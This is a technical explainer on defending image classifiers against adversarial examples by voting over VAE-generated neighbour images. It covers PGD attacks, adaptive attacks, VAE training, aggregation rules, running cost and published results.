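# Defending an image classifier by taking the consensus over similar images made by a variational autoencoder

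## What is this defence for, and what must a reader know first?

An image classifier assigns a label such as "cat" or "lorry" to a picture. An attacker can often make it assign the wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. One defence leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second model, a variational autoencoder (VAE), in front of it. The VAE generates several images that resemble the input, the classifier labels each one, and the system returns the consensus label.

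The *base classifier* is the ordinary classifier inside this system. The *neighbours* of an input are the similar images generated for it, and the *consensus prediction* is the label they jointly produce.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An *adversarial example* is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change, so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person sees no relevant difference. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted a photograph's colour values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, had labelled the original photograph "panda" and then labelled the changed one "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

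Goodfellow and colleagues explain that many small changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker can raise the score by $\epsilon m n$ by increasing each value by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and decreasing it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative. The change in the score grows with $n$, even though each value still moves by only $\epsilon$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a shift of 0.03 in each of them moves the score by about 92 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects tend to cancel.

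Neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the trick to work on them. In the same paper, one network misclassified 89.4% of images of handwritten digits altered with a larger shift of 0.25. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so a high confidence score does not show that an input is safe.

To make tests comparable, researchers fix in advance how much the attacker may change. They state this *budget* in a norm, which is a measure of the size of a change. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Two norms matter most:

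$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. An 8-bit image has 255 steps between black and full brightness, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the combined size of the changes to all values. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on a 32-by-32 colour image, the attacker could move one value by half the range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each.

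*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both of these budgets for its public leaderboard on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. These budgets are small enough that the true label should stay the same. Real attackers need not keep to them, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes such budgets as highly limited in how well they represent real threats. It still recommends using them, because they are precise and because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

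### Projected gradient descent

Within a budget, the attacker has to search for a change that works. The standard search is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of robustness testing. It starts from a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when a classifier with weights $\theta$ does badly at giving image $x$ its true label $y$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes a small step in that direction, brings the image back inside the budget if the step has left it, and repeats:

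$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

In this formula $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget by the nearest one inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, projecting just means clipping each pixel value. (The name is slightly confusing: the attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

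*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses typical settings, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of 2/255 each. Four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the budget, so most of the run is a search along that edge and inside it.

To test how well PGD searches for adversarial images, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five example images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from networks that always give the same output for the same input and have usable gradients. A defence that generates random neighbours does not fit that description, so the result of a plain PGD attack on it is less reliable.

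Many current papers therefore also report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one looks for the smallest change to the image that causes a misclassification, and one uses no gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that AutoAttack is widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

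### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker knows a model's weights and can compute its gradients. For a defended system, the term doesn't specify which parts the attacker knows. One attacker might know only the base classifier and run PGD on it without accounting for the VAE. Another might also know the encoder, the decoder, the number of neighbours and the voting rule, and attack the whole system at once. An attack designed for the whole defended system is called an *adaptive attack*.

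Only adaptive attacks, which are designed against the whole defended system, really test a defence. If an attacker fits a change to the base classifier alone, the VAE redraws the image before it reaches that classifier, so the attack may fail only because it was designed for a different system. A real attacker could target the defended system instead. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the design secret. A defender may keep secret the random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but must assume that the attacker knows their distribution. They say a defence must pass tests against non-adaptive attackers, but judge these tests to be "of very limited utility" because passing them proves little.

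Standard attacks can also miss adversarial examples. A defence may cause *gradient masking*, where gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist. Attacks on random defences need *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which averages gradients over many runs. Even a defence with no VAE and no vote can seem more robust than it is. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, one model classifies 44.78% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but 42.25% under a version of PGD that works around the model's unusual added component.

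### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE, which learns how a collection of data could have arisen from a few hidden variables. A VAE consists of two neural networks. The *encoder* takes an image $x$ and outputs two short vectors, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ (whose square is the variance). These describe a bell-shaped cloud of *latent codes*, $q(z \mid x)$, rather than a single code. The *decoder* turns one code $z$ back into an image.

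Drawing a code from the cloud takes one line:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\xi$ is a vector of standard normal noise and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. All the randomness sits in $\xi$, so gradients can pass through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ during training. An attacker who knows the VAE can use the same route to compute gradients back to the input image. Encoding is also cheap: as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains, a single encoder network serves every image, so a new image needs one pass through it and no separate search.

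Training adjusts both networks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[-\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term is the *reconstruction error*. Here $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability density that the decoder assigns to the original image given code $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over codes drawn from the cloud. If the decoder is a Gaussian of fixed variance, a common choice, this term is the squared pixel difference between the original and the decoded image, apart from constants.

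The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. It compares the image's cloud with the *prior* $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution centred on zero. For Gaussian clouds it has an exact form:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The KL term is zero for a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2 to the term, and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8. Some variational autoencoders multiply the whole term by a weight $\beta$ to make it count for more or less.

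This loss doesn't use class labels. A plain VAE learns which images look alike, but images that look alike may belong to different classes.

The defence relies on nearby codes decoding to similar images, which they tend to do mainly because of the noise in the encoder. The reconstruction error averages over the whole cloud of codes for $x$, so the decoder has to return something close to $x$ from every likely code in it, not only from the centre. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that without the noise, a sufficiently powerful encoder and decoder could behave like a lookup table, with very different images stored at almost identical codes and nothing in the training to prevent it. *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (2019) argues that a VAE amounts to an ordinary autoencoder with noise added to the decoder's input,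 and that this noise smooths the decoder. The KL term keeps the noise from shrinking to nothing by penalising very narrow clouds.

How far does the smoothness go? *Generative Models* (2026) gives the optimistic account, in which training avoids "holes" where the decoder would produce nonsense. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, is more guarded. He analyses a simplified VAE in which a single prototype image stands for each class, and finds that the best possible decoder blends the prototypes wherever their clouds overlap. The latent space then divides into regions that each decode to one class, with narrow walls between them. For two equally common classes with prototypes $a$ and $-a$ and a one-dimensional code, the decoded image is

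$$f(z) = a \tanh(z/\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the width of the wall. Far from $z = 0$ the output hardly changes. Inside the wall it runs from one class to the other over a short distance. Lowering $\beta$ makes the wall thinner without removing it.

Real image classes are much more varied than single prototypes, but the picture suggests that a vote over neighbours should be safe when the input's code lies deep inside a region, because its neighbours will all belong to one class. If the code lies near a boundary between regions, the neighbours may come from both sides or be blends that belong to neither class.

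A smooth decoder also doesn't guarantee that two nearly identical images receive nearby codes. That depends on the encoder, which attackers can exploit. Willetts and colleagues show a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman with a small distortion that makes a standard VAE reconstruct a face much like the editor Anna Wintour's.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

*Clean accuracy* is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly when nobody attacks it. *Robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly under a given attack at a given strength. Under Croce and colleagues' strict definition, an image counts only if the prediction stays correct for every change within the budget. Checking every change is generally infeasible, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better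 attack can only lower it. Certified methods such as *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, prove a lower bound.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the results of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best undefended classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Even the most robust model therefore loses some clean accuracy, and the drawbacks of a VAE defence have to be weighed against these figures.

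RobustBench excludes classifiers with random components, partly because the standard attacks are much less effective against them and partly because the same image may receive different labels on different runs, which changes what robust accuracy means. This rules out a defence that samples its neighbours at random, so its results come from individual papers, which use different attacks and budgets.

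### The defence and its relatives

This defence uses a VAE to sample codes near the input's code, then has an unmodified classifier vote on the decoded images. That exact method has no recognised founding paper, and most of the evidence about it comes from related defences. The largest group is *purification*, which replaces the input with a cleaned reconstruction before classification, usually a single one with no vote. Luo and Pfister (2018), in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, built an early VAE purifier and argued that its randomness makes it harder to attack. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, keep the codes for an image's coarse features and resample those for its fine detail, which is closer to generating a similar image. Sample-and-aggregate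 defences generate several images and combine the classifier's outputs. The main VAE example is CARSO, from *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023), but its VAE works from the classifier's internal activations rather than a code for the image itself, and its classifier was trained to resist attacks. Latent-space smoothing adds noise to codes and takes a vote, to try to prove that the answer is stable. Classifiers built out of a VAE, such as the one that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines, are less closely related, because the VAE itself produces the label and there is no separate classifier to protect.

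## How are the similar images made, and how is one answer formed from them?

The defence takes six steps. Write $f$ for the base classifier, which returns a probability for each class, and $g$ for the decoder.

1. Encode the input $x$ to get the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of its cloud of codes.
2. Draw $N$ codes $z_1, \dots, z_N$ around $\mu(x)$.
3. Decode each code into a neighbour, $\hat{x}_i = g(z_i)$.
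4. Run the base classifier on each neighbour.
5. Combine the $N$ outputs into one label, for example by counting how many neighbours each class wins.
6. Return that label if enough neighbours support it, and otherwise abstain, which means giving no label.

With a simple vote, the share of neighbours that class $c$ wins is

$$v_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k f_k(g(z_i)) = c\right]$$

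where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The system returns the class with the largest share, provided that this share reaches a threshold $\tau$. A system that must always answer sets $\tau = 0$.

The base classifier never sees the input itself. Whatever an attacker does to $x$ can affect the answer only by changing the codes.

### A published version, and the contrast with a single reconstruction

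The closest match in the literature is *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025). It adds Gaussian noise in the latent space of a pretrained VAE, decodes ten images, runs the rest of the system on each and returns the most frequent label. This is the same as the method above, apart from the option to abstain.

Here, the method protects ImageBind rather than an ordinary classifier. ImageBind turns pictures, text and other data into vectors, so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar vectors. The attacker alters a picture slightly until its vector resembles that of a chosen text. In the main test, another model, BindDiffusion, generated a new picture from the vector, and a classifier labelled it. The table gives the share of correct labels.

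| Defence | Unattacked images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% |
| One VAE reconstruction | 43% | 22% |
| Vote over ten VAE samples | 46% | 43% |
| One diffusion-model reconstruction | 39% | 25% |
| Vote over ten diffusion-model samples | 45% | 34% |

(A diffusion model is a generator that removes noise from an image in many small steps.)

Voting nearly doubled the VAE's score on attacked images. This is the most direct evidence that several samples can beat one, but it is weak evidence that voting would help an ordinary classifier. When the classifier labelled the purified pictures without BindDiffusion, one reconstruction and the vote both scored 78% on attacked images, compared with 77% without any defence. The attack was aimed at ImageBind's vectors, so it barely affected the classifier. The ten runs also average out BindDiffusion's own randomness, so some of the gain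 in the table may not come from the VAE's samples. In a further test, where the system wrote a description of each picture, extra samples brought no significant improvement.

The consensus method classifies each similar image separately and then combines the classifier's answers. Averaging the images into one picture first would not help, because an average of slightly different pictures is blurred. Ordinary purification, as in *Defense-VAE* (2018), stops after one reconstruction. It needs only one decoder pass and one classifier pass, but a single unlucky draw can decide the answer. *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Liang and Chen) generates 1,000 similar faces but passes only the one nearest to the input to the recogniser, so it does not form a consensus either.

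A similar method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, find the code from which StyleGAN2, a GAN, best reproduces a photograph, vary that code, and average the classifier's outputs on the resulting images. They mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they also tested three attacks on a classifier that detects smiles. A single reconstruction recovered much of the lost accuracy under all three attacks, and averaging over several images recovered more under two of them.

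### Drawing the codes

The simplest choice is to sample from the encoder's own distribution, $z_i = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \xi_i$, with fresh standard normal noise $\xi_i$ for each neighbour. The decoder was trained to reproduce $x$ from such codes, so the neighbours should stay close to the input. But if the encoder's standard deviations are very small, the $N$ neighbours are almost copies, and voting over them adds little to a single reconstruction. Luo and Pfister, who draw one code in this way, lowered the weight $\beta$ on the KL term to get better reconstructions with less randomness. This suits purifying an image with a single reconstruction, but a vote needs some variety among the neighbours. They also clip the noise to the range from −5 to 5 by default, which makes almost no difference because a standard normal value falls outside it less than once in a million draws.

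Sampling this way also means that the input determines how widely its neighbours are spread. *VOID* (2026) measured the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input, for five VAE encoders used in image generation. It was between 4.5 and 14.6 times as large for the output that sets the variance as for the mean. An attacker might therefore find it easier to change the spread of the codes than their centre, and could try to shrink the spread until the classifier gives all the neighbours the same wrong label. This is an inference, because *VOID* is about protecting pictures from imitation by image generators and includes no test against a vote.

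The defender can take this control away from the input by fixing the noise size:

$$z_i = \mu(x) + s\,\xi_i$$

At $s = 0$ all the neighbours are identical. As $s$ grows they become more varied, until they have little to do with the input. The value of $s$ can be misleading because noise adds up over coordinates. In a latent space with $d$ coordinates, the code moves by about $s\sqrt{d}$, so noise of 0.1 in each of 256 coordinates moves it by about 1.6. The right amount of noise also depends on the model. When adding noise to the codes that control large-scale features, Chai and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.3 for faces and from 1.0 to 2.0 for cars, and used held-out images to choose among them.

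Fixed noise has another drawback in a VAE. The encoder typically assigns a small standard deviation to coordinates that carry a lot of information about the image, and one close to 1 to coordinates that carry almost none. Equal noise in every coordinate can therefore scramble the informative ones while barely changing the others, which produces neighbours that the decoder never learned to match to $x$.

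Some generators have several levels of code, with the first levels controlling the overall layout and the last ones the fine detail. Serez and colleagues use this to vary an image much more without changing its class. At each level $j$ they mix the encoded code $z_j^{\mathrm{e}}$ with a fresh random code $z_j^{\mathrm{s}}$:

$$z_j = (1 - \alpha_j)\,z_j^{\mathrm{e}} + \alpha_j\,z_j^{\mathrm{s}}$$

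An $\alpha_j$ of 0 leaves the level unchanged, and an $\alpha_j$ of 1 replaces it. In the simplest schedule, $\alpha_j$ rises in equal steps from the coarsest level to the finest. With 24 levels, it goes from about 0.04 to 1. The procedure produces one purified image, but repeating it with fresh random codes would give a set of similar images for a vote.

Such neighbours keep the input's main shapes but can differ in colour, texture and background, so their pixel values can be far from the input's. The method works only if the label depends on the coarse levels. Serez and colleagues had to cap $\alpha_j$ at 0.7 in two of their three tasks because higher values reduced clean accuracy. Chai and colleagues found a similar limit with StyleGAN2. Redrawing its fine codes changes colours, which is harmless for detecting a smile but not for recognising hair colour. When the ensemble included such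 changes, accuracy rose from 93.17% to 94.47% for "wearing lipstick" and fell from 89.41% to 89.14% for "black hair". They did not change the middle levels because doing so could alter the object's identity.

All of these methods assume that the encoder puts the centre in roughly the right place. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) hypothesises that an attack moves the code to a place that is improbable under the VAE's own model of the image. It proposes using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that spends most of its time among probable codes, to move the code back to a more probable place before decoding. The walk uses the decoder to check many candidate codes, which adds computation at run time.

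### What "visually similar" means

There are at least three ways to judge whether a neighbour resembles the input. Pixel distance compares the two images value by value. Perceptual distance, for which LPIPS is a common measure, compares a neural network's responses to them. The third is whether a person would give both images the same label. A vote depends on this last test, which no formula measures.

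Pixel distance is a poor substitute for visual similarity. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by half a stripe changes almost every pixel, though a person sees the same shirt. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) reports that many images that resemble an original lie outside a small $\ell_2$ distance from it. The classifier also mislabeled about half of the images generated within such a distance, so closeness in pixels did not ensure a stable label either.

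A VAE's pixel error can improve while its perceptual error gets worse. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), a modified VAE raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio of its reconstructions, a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error, from 23.68 to 24.46, which means the error fell by roughly 16%. But the LPIPS distance, a perceptual measure, rose slightly from 0.14 to 0.15. A defender who picks a VAE by pixel error alone may therefore get neighbours that look a little less like the input.

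Nearby codes are also not guaranteed to decode to similar images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) describes attacks that ruin the decoded image by making a small, deliberately chosen change to its code. Random noise is unlikely to produce such a change, but the result means that similar images can't be defined simply as those with nearby codes.

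*ELVAE* (2026) reports how often changing a code changes the label for handwritten digits. A separate classifier, correct on 98.84% of real test digits, labelled images decoded from perturbed codes. The label changed in about 4% to 8% of cases, depending on the group of images and the kind of perturbation. It changed up to 1.7 times as often for images for which the VAE had the least evidence as for those for which it had the most. A majority vote can still be right when a few of an image's neighbours are wrong, but even at these average rates, some images may have mostly wrong neighbours. Digits are also an easy case, with ten classes and plain backgrounds.

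Similarity can be learned from examples instead. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, argue that many changes that people ignore, such as a change in lighting, are practically impossible to write down as equations. They collect pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, and train a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives the original image as well as a code. The images similar to $x$ are then

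$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\}$$

so the radius $\epsilon$ sets how much variation counts as similar. They used sets learned from common image corruptions, such as blur, to train classifiers, and sets learned from photographs of the same scene under different lights to train models that divide an image into labelled regions. Using it for a vote would bring a new risk. The decoder sees $x$ directly, so an attacker's change to $x$ could pass straight into every neighbour without going through the code.

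### Combining the classifier's outputs

Three rules are common for combining the classifier's outputs on the similar images into one answer. Majority vote counts how many of the images the classifier assigns to each class. Mean probability averages the classifier's probabilities over the images. Mean logit averages the *logits*, the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Chai and colleagues average logits, while Akbarian and colleagues count votes.

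The rules often agree, but they need not. Suppose that a classifier chooses between cat, dog and fox, and that five neighbours produce the following probabilities. (The natural logarithm of a probability serves as the logit here. Real logits may differ from it by a constant for each neighbour, which does not affect the winner.)

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours 1, 2 and 3, each | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
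| Neighbours 4 and 5, each | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Votes | **3** | 2 | 0 |
| Mean probability | 0.304 | **0.372** | 0.324 |
| Mean logit | −2.26 | −2.39 | **−1.40** |

The vote returns "cat", the mean probability "dog" and the mean logit "fox". Cat is the top class for three neighbours, and the vote counts each of them fully even though the margins are narrow. Dog has the highest mean probability because the classifier gives it a very high probability on two neighbours. Fox is not the top class for any neighbour, but it is the only class that never gets a near-zero probability, which would greatly lower its mean logit.

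A defence needs to limit how far a single bad neighbour can push the result. In a vote, it can move one vote from one class to another. Under mean probability, it can change a class's average by at most $1/N$. Its effect on a mean logit has no such limit. If neighbour 5 gave cat a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and the difference went to dog, cat's mean probability would fall by only 0.002 but its mean logit would fall by 0.92. One extreme neighbour can therefore rule out a class that the other four support. Adversarial examples often produce very confident mistakes, so this is a real weakness of mean logits.

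Voting ignores how much probability the classifier assigns to its chosen class, so a neighbour classified as a cat with 51% probability counts as much as one with 99%. With few neighbours, there may also be ties. A vote also changes in jumps, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. This can make the defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker can attack the mean probability instead and then check the effect on the vote.

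Some rules combine voting and averaging. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) uses five randomly shifted, rescaled, blurred and brightened copies of a scan, without a VAE. A majority vote first decides which pixels belong to the nodule. The system then averages the five probability maps, giving more weight to predictions that agree with the majority. CARSO uses its own aggregation rule.

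### Number of neighbours and the threshold

Adding similar images makes the answer more stable, with diminishing returns. Akbarian and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about ten samples. Chai and colleagues used 31 generated images plus the original, and saw little gain beyond about 16.

Those plateaus are in average accuracy, so answers on difficult images may still be unstable. For example, an image might have 60% of its possible neighbours labelled correctly and the other 40% all given the same wrong label. With ten random neighbours, the correct label wins 63% of the time, the wrong one wins 17% of the time, and the rest are ties. With 100 neighbours, the correct label wins about 97% of the time. If the correct share is below one half in such a two-way contest, adding more neighbours makes the wrong label more likely to win.

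A threshold reduces wrong answers by making the system abstain when too few neighbours agree. If the same system with ten neighbours answers only when at least seven agree, it returns the wrong label in about 5% of runs instead of 17%, but it returns the right one in only 38% and abstains in 56%. Before the VAE version, *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) proposed sending several versions of an input to a classifier and accepting the prediction only if a majority agreed.

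Abstention makes sense where a person can take over, such as in reading medical scans. It is less useful in a system that has to act immediately. It also gives an attacker an easier goal, since causing disagreement may be enough to stop the system from working. Anyone reporting test results needs to say how they counted abstentions, because a system that abstains on every hard image could have excellent accuracy on the few it answers.

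### Running cost

Let $E$, $D$ and $C$ be the costs of one pass through the encoder, the decoder and the base classifier. An undefended prediction costs $C$, and a single purified one costs $E + D + C$. The consensus prediction costs

$$E + N(D + C)$$

because the encoder runs once and everything else runs $N$ times. The neighbours don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle them in parallel. That shortens the wait without reducing the total amount of computation.

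Published figures can understate how much computation the defense needs. Akbarian and colleagues put the VAE's share of their running time below 2%, with 0.3 seconds against 18.28 seconds for the rest of the pipeline. The VAE needs 3.57 trillion operations and the rest needs 155.6 trillion. But their voting rule requires a prediction for each of the ten samples, so the rest of the pipeline must run ten times too. The total is nearly 1,600 trillion operations, about ten times as many as without the defense, and almost all of them come from running the rest of the pipeline repeatedly.

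A VAE at least avoids the 30-to-45-second search that Chai and colleagues run on each image to refine its StyleGAN2 code.

### Blurred reconstructions and clean accuracy

VAEs tend to produce blurry images, partly because they are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error. Suppose a code doesn't specify whether a cat's whisker lies one pixel to the left or to the right. The decoder minimises its expected squared error by drawing both possible whiskers at half strength. Over a whole image, this blurs fur, edges and text, which a classifier trained on sharp photographs may depend on.

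The loss of accuracy varies widely between models. In Akbarian and colleagues' tests on unattacked images, direct classification was 85% accurate without a defence, 84% after their large pretrained VAE, and 65% after an ordinary autoencoder. Luo and Pfister's smaller VAE did worse on CIFAR-10. Their classifier scored 86.6% on untouched images, but 70.9% with the VAE under the weakest attack they tested. The attack accounts for part of that gap, and the VAE still helped, as the undefended classifier scored 49.6% under the same attack. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) inserted VAEs among a digit classifier's internal features instead of in front of it. Clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 95.7% with deterministic reconstructions and to 97.2% with random ones. For the GAN version, Chai and colleagues found that reconstructions of CIFAR-10's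 varied images were harder to classify than the originals, and that adding them to the ensemble brought no benefit.

Voting can't correct a mistake caused by damage that all the similar images share. If ten images have all lost the texture that distinguishes a wolf from a husky, the classifier will make the same mistake on all ten.

Each available remedy gives something up. Lowering $\beta$ sharpens the images but makes the neighbours more alike. Retraining the classifier on generated images helped Chai and colleagues, whose accuracy on three types of car rose from 96.9% to 97.9%, but the defence then no longer works with an unmodified classifier. They also mixed the original photograph back into the average:

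$$y = (1 - \alpha)\,C(x) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(\hat{x}_i)$$

Here $C(\cdot)$ denotes the classifier's logits, and $\alpha$ is a single weight chosen on held-out images. This works well for ordinary photographs because the original retains detail that the generator loses. In a defence, however, $x$ may be the attacked image, and the term $(1-\alpha)\,C(x)$ lets the attack influence the answer without passing through the generator.

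## Why would the neighbours be classified correctly when the input is not?

The usual explanation is geometric, and it has four steps:

1. Natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values.
2. An attack pushes the input off this surface, to a place where the classifier saw no training images.
3. The VAE has learned the surface, so encoding and decoding the input brings it back.
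4. The true class fills most of the region around the returned image, so the classifier labels most of the neighbours correctly.

### Natural images as a surface

The manifold hypothesis is the idea that high-dimensional data lie on or near a lower-dimensional surface, or *manifold*. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019) names it as the assumption behind methods that learn such surfaces. A small colour image whose 3,072 values are picked at random looks like static. Photographs of cats differ in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and fur colour. A VAE builds in the assumption, because a decoder that takes codes of 128 numbers can only produce images on a surface of at most 128 dimensions.

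Returning to such a surface could remove most of a small change. If each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. On average, only 128/3,072 of its squared length lies along a flat 128-dimensional surface, so moving to the nearest point on the surface would cut the length to about 0.36. But an attacker doesn't choose directions at random, and moving to the surface would remove none of a change that points along it.

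Some evidence suggests that ordinary attacks do leave the surface. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) cites PixelDefend, an earlier defence whose generative model assigned low probability to adversarial images. In *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues found that attacks raised both the reconstruction error and the KL term of a VAE. The shift was clear for the handwritten digits of MNIST but less obvious for CIFAR-10, where backgrounds vary more.

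It is less certain that the autoencoder can return an attacked image to the surface. A true projection would search for the closest image on the surface, whereas the encoder makes a single estimate and has normally been trained only on unattacked images. Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, reports that adversarial examples tend to land in "holes", regions of the latent space that ordinary images leave empty. This fits the view that attacked images are abnormal, and it could help to detect them. However, it makes them harder to repair, because the decoder has not been trained on codes from these holes and may produce an image nothing like the original.

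### Voting over random points in a cube

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, tested without a VAE whether most points around an attacked image are classified correctly. They altered an MNIST image of a 0 so that a classifier labelled it as each of the other nine digits, using three attacks by Carlini and Wagner that look for the smallest change that works. Around each altered image, they drew 10,000 random points from a cube in which every pixel value could differ from the image's by up to 0.3. For most of the altered images, the classifier labelled a majority of these points 0.

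If a flat boundary separates two classes and the centre of a symmetric cube is on the wrong side, at least half of the cube is on the wrong side too, so most neighbours could not be classified correctly. The misclassified region around these images must therefore be something like a thin wedge or pocket. The cube for an MNIST image is also lopsided, since most pixels are black and can only get brighter, which may explain part of the result. A VAE defence depends less on the shape of the boundary because it moves the centre before it samples. If the move takes the centre back across a flat boundary, most neighbours will be on the correct side.

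Cao and Gong turned the measurement into a defence that classifies 1,000 random points from the cube and returns the most frequent label. They enlarged the cube in steps of 0.01 as long as accuracy on unattacked images stayed at least as high as the base classifier's. This gave a size of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed at 99.4% and 90.1%. The table shows how often attacks that always fooled the base classifier also fooled the vote.

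| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest $\ell_2$ change, attacker chooses the wrong label | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Smallest $\ell_2$ change, any wrong label | 19% | 16% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps, any wrong label | 18% | 85% |
| Large changes to few pixels, attacker chooses the wrong label | 53% | 78% |
| $\ell_2$ change with a safety margin, attacker chooses the wrong label | 100% | 100% |

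The vote works best against attacks that stop as soon as they cross the boundary. In the last row, the attacker keeps going until the wrong class leads by a set margin, tries several margins, and keeps the smallest change that fools the vote. On CIFAR-10, the vote raised the average $\ell_2$ change needed from 0.18 for the base classifier to 0.26. Both figures are well below the usual budget of 0.5, so the vote does not stop the attack at the strength researchers now test. The attack ran on the base classifier, so it did not need gradients of the vote.

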